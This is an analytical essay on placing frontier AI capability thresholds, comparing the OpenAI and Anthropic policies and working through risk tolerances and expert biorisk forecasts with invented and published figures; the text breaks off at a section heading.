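# Can conditional expert forecasts justify where frontier AI capability thresholds are placed?

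## Capability thresholds and how they are placed now

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might announce that once one of its models can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, it will withhold that model until it has protections against misuse. These thresholds are central to the safety policies of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic published its first set in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies by the following year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared the three policies, which covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous action, among other things.

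The practice spread through commitments that 16 companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to set out thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. Governments stated a similar intention in a ministerial declaration. The commitments let companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, and the leading developers mostly chose capabilities. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these company policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Koessler and colleagues also worked.

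### What a developer must do at the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model reaches "High" when it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" when it poses a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. The safeguard requirement then applies during development, even if OpenAI plans no release, and the company commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

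This has happened once, on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. That description closely follows the Critical entry in the April 2025 framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI suspended some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it was still assessing Astra, after another of its models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or passing the framework's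 thresholds.

Anthropic's first policy was just as firm, committing the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, is looser. For each threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and those it thinks the whole industry ought to take. Anthropic says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures by itself. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying in some circumstances, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The "must" in the definition of a capability threshold therefore varies in strength between companies, and can change within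 one company over time.

### Why the line is drawn in capability when the worry is harm

Koessler and colleagues use a definition of risk from risk management, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Capability is a cause of risk and a rough proxy for it. The same capability that helps a chemist find a new medicine may also help a terrorist find a new toxin, but whether anyone dies also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, how competent they are, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared.

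Developers use capability as a stand-in for risk because they can measure it. They can test whether a model answers hard virology questions or helps a student through a laboratory protocol, but not how often terrorists would succeed. Thresholds based on computing power involve the same trade-off. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training compute is easy to check but is an even weaker indicator of harm than capability. Koessler and colleagues accept computing power as a first filter and capability as the working trigger for safeguards, but they would prefer to use risk itself if anyone could estimate it reliably.

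To estimate the risk from a capability, someone has to judge how probable harm is if a model has that capability. Suppose 200 biology students attempt a difficult laboratory task, and 25 of the 100 with an AI model succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 with only a search engine. The model's *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, is 15 percentage points. Researchers then ask a panel how probable it is that a biological attack will kill more than 1,000 people in the next five years if a model with this uplift is on public sale. One panellist answers 3%. That is a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. In symbols, it is P(H | C) = 0.03, where H is the harm and C the capability. It does not include an estimate of how likely such a model is to appear.

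The same panellist puts the chance at 2% if no such model is on sale. The difference of one percentage point is the *marginal risk*, the increase in risk that the AI system causes over a stated baseline. *Elicitation* is the structured procedure for collecting such estimates. Everyone sees the same wording, writes down their reasons, and may revise their estimate after reading the others' answers. Some of the panel would be virologists or security specialists. Others might be *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, who may know little biology.

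If the company had said in advance that it would accept at most half a point of added risk, this panellist's answers would put the capability past the threshold. Koessler and colleagues propose placing thresholds in roughly this way, by setting a risk tolerance, modelling the path to harm and finding the capability at which the risk exceeds the tolerance. They want the result to inform the choice of threshold but not determine it.

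### Two biological thresholds compared

Anthropic and OpenAI have comparable thresholds for models that could help amateurs with known kinds of weapons. Anthropic's applies to systems "with the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's High threshold applies to a model that gives novices (defined similarly) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

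The two thresholds look alike, but a model could cross one and not the other. OpenAI measures the model's help against a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic names no baseline for this threshold. Anthropic's wording also covers deploying the weapon, which may well be harder than making it, while OpenAI's covers only creating it. They also differ in the size of the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

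Neither company attaches a figure to its key adjective. In the invented trial, the success rate rose from 10% to 25%. Even with perfect data, a tester could not tell from the policies whether that increase counts as "significant" help or "meaningful" assistance.

OpenAI's published reason for where it places a threshold is a threat model, which describes how someone could get from the capability to a severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves each threat model. The framework associates the High biological threshold with a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors using known agents. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if the risk passes five tests. The risk must be plausible, in that someone can trace a causal pathway to severe harm. It must also be measurable and severe. It must be new, in that people could not cause the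 same outcome with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Anthropic explains where it places a threshold mainly in the threshold's wording and the policy's change log. Its second biological threshold, for novel weapons, is the more informative one. A model reaches it when it can substitute for scarce experts, of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world, and so enable a well-funded team to take a new weapon from design to use, with potential damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic reasons that expertise is currently the main barrier to such weapons, so a model that supplies it removes that barrier. The policy does not include an estimate of how much more probable an attack then becomes.

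Anthropic has also changed its threshold over time. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The current threshold concerns teams with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, resources Anthropic considers realistic for actual attackers. Anthropic (2026) says it made the latest revision, in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern".

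### Possibility and likelihood

Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to. They thought this would make thresholds too strict, since a possible harm may never happen if attackers lack access or defences improve.

One of Anthropic's early thresholds bears them out. The 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. It explained that it had wanted to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", and now believed that abilities at that level did not call for the stronger safeguards. Leaving out likelihood can also lead to a threshold that is too high. If very many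 people would attempt an attack, even a modest improvement in each one's chances of success could add more risk than the public would tolerate, and a threshold set at dramatic assistance would miss it.

The observation needs some amendment because the current versions include likelihood in both their wording and their procedures. OpenAI's biological entry contains the word, and Anthropic recommends that a developer at the amateur threshold argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe. OpenAI also commits to evaluating how likely severe harm is in actual deployment, given its safeguards. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it analyses the risk that remains after its protections and explains whether the benefits justify it.

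But nearly all of this comes after a threshold has been set, and helps a company decide whether its safeguards suffice for a model it already has. The 2024 observation still largely holds for how these two companies place their thresholds. OpenAI's first test is plausibility, and Anthropic's amateur threshold depends on "serious potential". OpenAI quantifies severity but not likelihood, and Anthropic gives a scale of harm for its biological thresholds but no probability. Without probabilities, it is impossible to tell whether a company's biological and cyber thresholds are set at similar levels of risk, or whether Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI.

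Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are more numerical, and one of them already depends on a forecast. Anthropic counts its threshold as crossed if, among other conditions, it observes *or expects* AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier pace. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, at the Critical level, is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. However, the forecast is about when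 Anthropic will reach that level of capability, and it includes no probability of harm that would explain why the threshold is set at double the earlier pace and not triple.

Experts have not agreed on how to justify a particular capability threshold. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society about 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that thresholds should be justified. About 130 people answered the part on how to justify capability thresholds, but they reached no consensus on options that included threat models, uplift studies and risk limits set in advance. Many also recognized that risk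 limits are difficult to use because reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and companies may underestimate risks, knowingly or not, to stay below a limit. The survey is weaker evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea at all, because Schuett and colleagues did not ask that directly and warn that their questions may have implied that they are.

Companies are also still looking for a basis for their thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested comparing models by combining other tests with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A shared measure would make it easier to see which companies had reached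 a given threshold. Someone would still have to justify where the threshold is placed, and skill at predicting text is even less directly related to harm than skill at biology.

An estimate of the probability of harm would provide the kind of reason for placing the biological thresholds that is now missing. It would have to rely largely on human judgement about events that have rarely or never happened, and companies with a stake in the answer would often request it. The question is whether a forecast of harm, given a capability, can justify placing a threshold at that capability.

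## How a risk tolerance and a forecast would fix a threshold

Setting a capability threshold requires both a forecast of harm and a *risk tolerance*, which is the largest probability of a specified harm, or increase in that probability, that a decision-maker has said it will accept. Koessler and colleagues call this a "risk threshold". The decision-maker can then calculate the capability threshold from the tolerance and a set of forecasts for models of different ability.

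### The rule

Take one harm, such as a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and one scale of capability, c. Let R(c) be the forecast probability of that harm in a year if a model at level c is on sale with a stated set of safeguards. Let R<sub>0</sub> be the yearly probability without the model, and t the tolerance. The threshold T is the lowest level at which the added risk reaches the tolerance:

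T = min { c : R(c) − R<sub>0</sub> ≥ t }

The values of R(c) at several levels of capability form a *risk curve*. Converted to yearly rates, the panellist's answers in the invented biology example come to about 0.6% with a model of 15 points' uplift on sale and 0.4% without it, and the company's tolerance to 0.1 points. Suppose the panellist also answers for weaker and stronger models:

| Uplift in the laboratory trial | Forecast risk per year | Added risk (percentage points) |
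|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.40% | – |
| 5 points | 0.43% | 0.03 |
| 10 points | 0.50% | 0.10 |
| 15 points | 0.60% | 0.20 |
| 25 points | 0.90% | 0.50 |

The threshold falls at 10 points of uplift, and the company can use this figure instead of "significant" help. But doubling the tolerance would raise the threshold to 15 points, and so would using the forecast of a panellist who thought each model half as dangerous.

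Koessler and colleagues point out that building a biological weapon may take several years, so a count of harm in the 12 months after release could miss the harm from such a weapon. R(c) makes more sense as a yearly rate, measured after attackers have had time to use the model.

The same rule works with expected deaths. For each possible death toll n, multiply n by its yearly probability given the capability, and add up the results:

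E(c) = Σ n × P(n deaths | c)

The threshold is then the lowest c at which E(c) exceeds its baseline by some number of deaths a year. The same rule works if harm is measured in money. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk without language models from historical rates, case studies and expert feedback, and then estimate how much the models add. Their method can produce a range for expected yearly damage.

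The threshold can depend on whether the risk tolerance limits probability or expected deaths. If an attack kills 2,000 people on average, raising its annual probability by 0.1 percentage points adds two expected deaths a year. A capability that adds a one in 100,000 annual chance of an epidemic killing 10 million people adds 100 expected deaths a year, yet it falls well within a probability limit of 0.1 percentage points. A limit on expected deaths accounts for this difference in severity, but the threshold then depends mostly on the extreme events that forecasters know least about.

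### What the rule takes for granted

The curve has to rise with capability. If a stronger model helped defenders more than attackers, the added risk could fall again beyond T, and the rule would put safeguards on models that did not need them. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where attackers and the people who patch software use the same skill to find flaws. A single scale also has to be able to represent capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, offers some support for this. It notes that capabilities tend to improve together, so a model good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

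Someone then has to place real models on the scale. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will have. A developer relying on such tests could place a model below T when its true capability is already above T.

Each curve holds for one set of safeguards. Forecasters can draw one curve for a model with ordinary safeguards and another for the same model with stronger ones. Applying the same risk tolerance to both gives two thresholds, one where the stronger safeguards become necessary and one where even those are no longer enough. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar, with categories based on expected harm and a response to each category specified in advance. Safeguards are hard to hold fixed for open-weight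 models, which anyone can download and modify, because further training can weaken them. For these models, the curve without safeguards is the safer one to use.

The curve is also valid only while the number of attackers and the state of society's defences stay the same. Both will change, so it needs redrawing from time to time.

Finally, the tolerance has to come before the forecasts. Otherwise, a company that sees a forecast of 0.2 points of added risk could choose a tolerance of 0.25 to fit it. Koessler and colleagues add that the baseline must be established even earlier, because a limit on added risk means little until people know what risk it is added to.

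### From a tolerance to a capability in three steps

Koessler and colleagues would have a company or regulator set the tolerance, build a *risk model*, and then find the capability at which risk exceeds the tolerance. The risk model breaks the path from a capability to a harm into steps, each with its own quantity or probability. Suppose two groups a year attempt an attack. Each has a 10% chance of obtaining the pathogen, then a 10% chance of producing enough of it, then a 20% chance of releasing it in a way that kills more than 1,000 people. The yearly risk is about 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4%. If an AI model raises the chance at the production step from 10% to 15%, the risk becomes 0.6%. Virologists can say something useful about the production step even if they don't know how many groups want to attempt an attack.

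Koessler and colleagues suggest finding the critical capability by using the risk model together with records of near misses and small incidents, extrapolated trends, and sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs to see which ones matter). They cite the precedent of American nuclear regulators, who use stated safety goals when judging whether licensed plants need new general requirements.

Ideally a risk model would include every path to the harm, but that is extremely difficult, so Koessler and colleagues accept that developers may start with a few key scenarios. According to the workshop paper, a model that covers only some of the paths gives a lower bound on the risk, while setting a threshold may require an upper bound. If the estimated risk is too low, it reaches the tolerance only at a higher capability level, and the threshold is set too high.

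One remedy is to reduce the tolerance to match the scope of the forecast. American regulators of rocket launches used to apply a limit of 30 in a million each to explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits. By the same logic, a developer that has modelled one path to a biological attack should allow that path only part of its tolerance for biological attacks.

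Koessler and colleagues' main argument for using a risk tolerance is that it concerns harm to society directly, so it cannot single out a harmless capability by mistake. It can also apply the same unit to biological and cyber risks, which helps a company put its safety effort where the risk is greatest, though they concede that risk estimates alone would bring that benefit. The tolerance adds a commitment to act on the estimates, made before anyone has a reason to explain them away. A regulator could also set the tolerance and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it, without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date. But the regulator would then have to check the companies' estimates, and perhaps make its own.

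They still want the estimates only to inform the threshold, because the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and rare events with unknown causes are hard to estimate in any field. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. Capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. So a company might find that a threshold allows more risk than it had said it would accept, but keep the threshold because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. It would also weigh expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as several layers of protection.

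Letting a company overrule an estimate it distrusts is a fair response to poor evidence, but it restores much of the discretion that committing to a risk tolerance in advance was meant to remove. In Koessler and colleagues' example, the company uses that discretion to keep the laxer threshold. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates.

### Two stronger uses of forecasts

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes basing regulation directly on forecasts. He argues that observed capabilities may be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after something unmeasured has changed dangerously. A government or outside agency would build several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would separately estimate the probability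 of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. If the probability crossed a set level, the most natural response would be to pause frontier development while people carried out an audit. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Superforecasters would also contribute estimates, less often, until the AI systems had proved as accurate as they are.

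The trigger is now P(H | the developer's plans) ≥ t, and c no longer appears in it. Nobody has to put a model's abilities on a single scale or assume that risk rises along it. But a developer cannot tell in advance which capability will stop it, whereas it can test for a published capability threshold. The systems would protect trade secrets by releasing only probabilities to the public and giving sealed explanations to the regulator. The public would learn that a forecast had reached t but not why, which is a weak public justification.

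Abaluck leaves the trigger level open, apart from saying that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly call for immediate action. Abaluck also concedes that a high conditional forecast shows that some action is necessary, but not which action would help. To choose an action, regulators need to know how each possible response would change the probability.

A related problem with the rule for T is that R(c) − R<sub>0</sub> measures the effect of the model only if forecasters hold everything else equal when they imagine the two worlds. If a very capable model is on sale, its rivals are probably nearly as capable, and a forecaster who takes that into account will attribute the rivals' risk to the model.

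In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the threshold but making it probabilistic. They object that developers treat a model just below a cut-off as safe and one just above it as risky, without giving probabilities for either. They suggest using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others, and each variable has a probability that depends on the variables that influence it.

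In a toy example with two variables, experts forecast the risk from phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). They think there is a 60% chance that a model writes phishing messages as well as a professional. They put the chance of phishing outpacing defences at 30% if it does and 10% if it does not. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 22%. If a test then shows that the model does write as well as a professional, the probability rises to 30%. Jackson and colleagues cite real evidence of this kind, an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated AI phishing messages, about the same as for messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing.

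In a full network, the final variable might have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". An analyst could set the capability variables to one level after another and record the probability of "intolerable" each time to trace a risk curve. The analyst could also work backwards from an intolerable outcome to its most likely causes.

But a network of this kind needs someone to define "intolerable" and then decide what probability of it to accept. Jackson and colleagues' illustrative threshold includes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and they admit that it keeps some of the vagueness they criticise elsewhere. They propose no definitive threshold, and call the definition of intolerable risk "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

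The network still needs expert forecasts. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts have to estimate many of these where data are missing. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. But a network does show which judgements a result depends on. Abaluck's proposal gives the forecast more authority than Koessler and colleagues would, so it needs better forecasts. Abaluck accepts this, and would require the forecasting systems to perform well against human forecasters before anyone relied on them.

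### Where a tolerance could come from

Regulators in other industries have set risk tolerances in three ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some look at risks people already accept, such as that of driving. A few, notably in shipping, weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry or country, so many of them use the same limit for any one person's risk of death, one in a million per year.

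The limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary widely. Koessler and colleagues take the figures for accidents that kill 1,000 people from a survey by Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues (2020), *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials*.

| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
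| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

The acceptable annual risk of 1,000 deaths thus ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. An AI company could adopt almost any figure in that range and claim a respectable precedent.

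In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For AI, the two limits would give two capability thresholds, a lower one where a developer must start adding every reasonable safeguard and a higher one where it must not proceed.

The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. American aviation limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. An industry that flew 100 million hours a year could meet that limit and still expect such a failure every ten years. A frontier model is a single product with users all over the world, so it is not obvious how a limit written for one tunnel or one hour of flight would apply to it.

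Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than expected deaths would suggest. The Dutch nuclear limit on the annual probability of an accident is one in 100,000 for 10 deaths, and it falls with the square of the death toll, to one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Expected deaths at the limit therefore drop from one per 10,000 years to one per million years. A developer that was also stricter about large accidents could not express this with a single limit on expected deaths.

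Koessler and colleagues think a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI, since its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Shipping regulators looked at aviation to decide how much benefit should outweigh one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific advance never becomes revenue for the company whose model helped make it.

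### Total risk or added risk

None of these limits could apply to the total risk of an epidemic. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 and then COVID-19 each killed far more than 100,000 people, a rate of roughly one every 27 years, or about 4% a year. Forecasts for human-caused epidemics alone are lower, but still far above every limit in the table. If the tolerance covered total risk, R<sub>0</sub> would exceed it before anyone built a model, so T would sit at the bottom of the scale and even a model that provided no help would be over the threshold.

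The tolerance therefore has to cover marginal risk, the risk that AI adds, as the rule assumes. Koessler and colleagues recommend this wherever AI worsens an existing danger. They recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system escaping human control, the baseline is zero, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

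The borrowed limits are still unusable even after subtracting the baseline. One in a million is 0.0001 of a percentage point, and a panellist who estimates in tenths of a point cannot detect an increase that small. A company therefore has to either accept more added risk than these industries do or set its threshold at the first capability that forecasters think adds any risk.

The choice of baseline also matters. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the models already available. Suppose the tolerance is an increase of 0.1 percentage points, and each new model adds 0.09 points to the risk from its predecessors. If each model is compared only with its predecessors, ten models can raise the risk from 0.4% to 1.3% without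 any of them crossing the threshold. The second model would cross it if the baseline were fixed at the world before modern AI. Ziosi and colleagues call this gradual buildup of risk a "boiling frog" problem.

One argument for the moving baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally capable one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk of releasing a model in that situation as minimal. Some companies' policies go further and let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, objects that this reasoning lets each developer feel responsible only for its own small addition to a danger they are all creating.

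The moving baseline may well be right for judging a single release. But a threshold applies to many releases, so a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, is much safer. A fixed baseline will get harder to maintain, though. The workshop paper predicts that data on attacks carried out without AI will grow scarce as AI becomes part of attackers' ordinary work, so researchers may have to recruit people for trials to find out what attackers could do without it.

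### Who has the standing to set it

Most of the people who would die in an AI-assisted attack have no say in whether a company releases a model. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set risk tolerances, and that companies should set them only if regulators do not. Jackson and colleagues add that public opinion is slow to change safety standards when one group controls a risk and another bears it. The public can take part in setting tolerances. America's nuclear regulator held consultations on its safety goals, and Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for panels that bring together different interests.

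Members of a forecasting panel may know better than anyone how likely an attack is, but that does not entitle them to decide what likelihood is acceptable. If the same people supply both the forecast R(c) and the tolerance t, their values can influence the threshold and be mistaken for expertise.

Companies still set their own risk tolerances, mostly without numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance. That framework's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the assessors wanted the company to state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Lawmakers have begun to specify the severity. California's SB 53, as the workshop paper summarises it, concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It does not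 set a maximum acceptable yearly probability for such an event.

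## The forecasts gathered so far and the thresholds they imply

The calculations so far have used the answers of one invented panellist. Since 2025, researchers have asked real experts and superforecasters similar questions, mainly about epidemics and cyberattacks. These studies do not specify a risk tolerance, so turning their answers into thresholds means trying several tolerances.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

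For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. Each estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under each of 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached a particular level on some test in early 2026.

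The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. The added risk is 1.2 percentage points, so anyone willing to accept only one point of added risk would have to place a threshold at or below this level of performance, which a model had already reached by April 2025. Someone willing to accept two points could place it higher, but the survey gives little help in deciding how much higher. Its scenarios mostly concern different capabilities rather than successive levels of the same one, so most of the answers can't be combined into a curve showing how risk rises with capability.

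The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. In one scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if frontier models were closed and had protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With these measures, the added risk is 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.95. If the tolerance is half a point, they would move such a model from well past the threshold to well below it.

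But a developer controls only some of the measures. It can keep its model closed and train it to resist jailbreaking, but it cannot pass a law for DNA suppliers. If it cited the 0.4% figure to show that its safeguards were sufficient, it would be counting the effect of a law that may not exist. It would need a forecast for its own safeguards under the laws in force.

A single figure for the total risk also hides the reasoning behind it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes more of the reasoning visible with a risk model that has six quantities:

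- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus
- the share who would get past the police and other obstacles
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The model covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups, and it counts an outbreak as an epidemic if at least 10,000 people die. Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, estimated the quantities from past cases, comparisons with other kinds of violence, interviews and survey data.

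Righetti then supposed that a trial had found that AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus, and that AI could also help them plan an attack well enough to satisfy a panel of judges. Under these assumptions, and without new safeguards, Righetti's estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% before (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% after (0.1% to 3.3%).

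The added risk is therefore about 0.9 points according to Righetti and 0.5 according to the reviewers. With a tolerance of 0.75 points, the capability would be past the threshold on Righetti's figures but short of it on the reviewers'. Righetti's uncertainty range for the added risk, 0.1 to 10 points, is much wider than this disagreement and includes almost any tolerance that a company might seriously propose.

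| Source of the estimate | Capability assumed | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it | Added risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 46 experts | AI matches the best virology team on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 |
| Same survey | Half of non-experts can make an influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.95 |
| Same survey, with safeguards | Half of non-experts can make an influenza virus | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
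| Six-quantity model, author | Ten points' uplift, plus help with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% | about 0.9 |
| Six-quantity model, reviewers | Ten points' uplift, plus help with planning | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |

The central estimates are surprisingly close given how little direct evidence there is, but they are not independent. Righetti used data from the institute's survey for some of the quantities and drew the five superforecasters from its participants. All 11 reviewers had also read a draft containing Righetti's own estimates before giving theirs. Righetti acknowledges that better-informed reviewers are also more likely to anchor on what they have read. The definitions of harm also differ. A model restricted to lone attackers should give a lower figure than a survey about all human-caused epidemics, but the model's lower cutoff of 10,000 deaths should raise it.

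### What the six-quantity model reveals

Breaking the risk into parts lets a critic see which assumption drives the result. In Righetti's model, the number of people able to carry out an attack grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk grows sevenfold. Part of the growth in risk comes from Righetti's assumption that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology would be about twice as likely to try once they knew that AI made success more likely. Multiplying the central estimates gives a yearly risk of about 1.1% with this assumption and 0.7% without it. Removing the assumption therefore cuts the added risk from about one percentage point to about half a point, even though the AI model's test results stay the same.

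The assumption is plausible, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. But no test of an AI model can check it, and Righetti considers motivation especially hard to estimate. The credible ranges span several orders of magnitude, public records may miss many failed plots, and some answers in the survey looked unreasonably high. Much of the uncertainty about the threshold would therefore remain even after more laboratory trials. Government agencies with private intelligence might be able to reduce it.

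A threshold based on expected deaths would be far less certain than one based on probability. The typical range of the reviewers' answers spanned roughly a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the yearly risk and 1,000 for expected deaths.

Righetti compares the result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. On the central estimates, the AI capability adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. American emergency planners value a life at about $8.75 million, which puts the harm at roughly $100 billion a year. The report's summary treats $100 billion as OpenAI's threshold, but OpenAI sets its economic threshold at hundreds of billions, so the estimate clearly meets only the part of the definition about deaths.

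OpenAI's definition includes no probability, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is severe whether or not AI contributed, and whether its yearly chance is 1% or one in a million. If the definition referred to expected deaths per year, Righetti's estimate of 2,000 without the AI capability would arguably meet it already. The comparison confirms that this is the kind of harm OpenAI worries about, but it cannot show that ten points of uplift is the right place for a threshold. Righetti's other comparison, with the UK's National Risk Register, is more helpful because the register grades risks by both likelihood and impact. The AI scenario moves lone-attacker epidemics into a more concerning category on the register.

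### A threshold worked out from real forecasts

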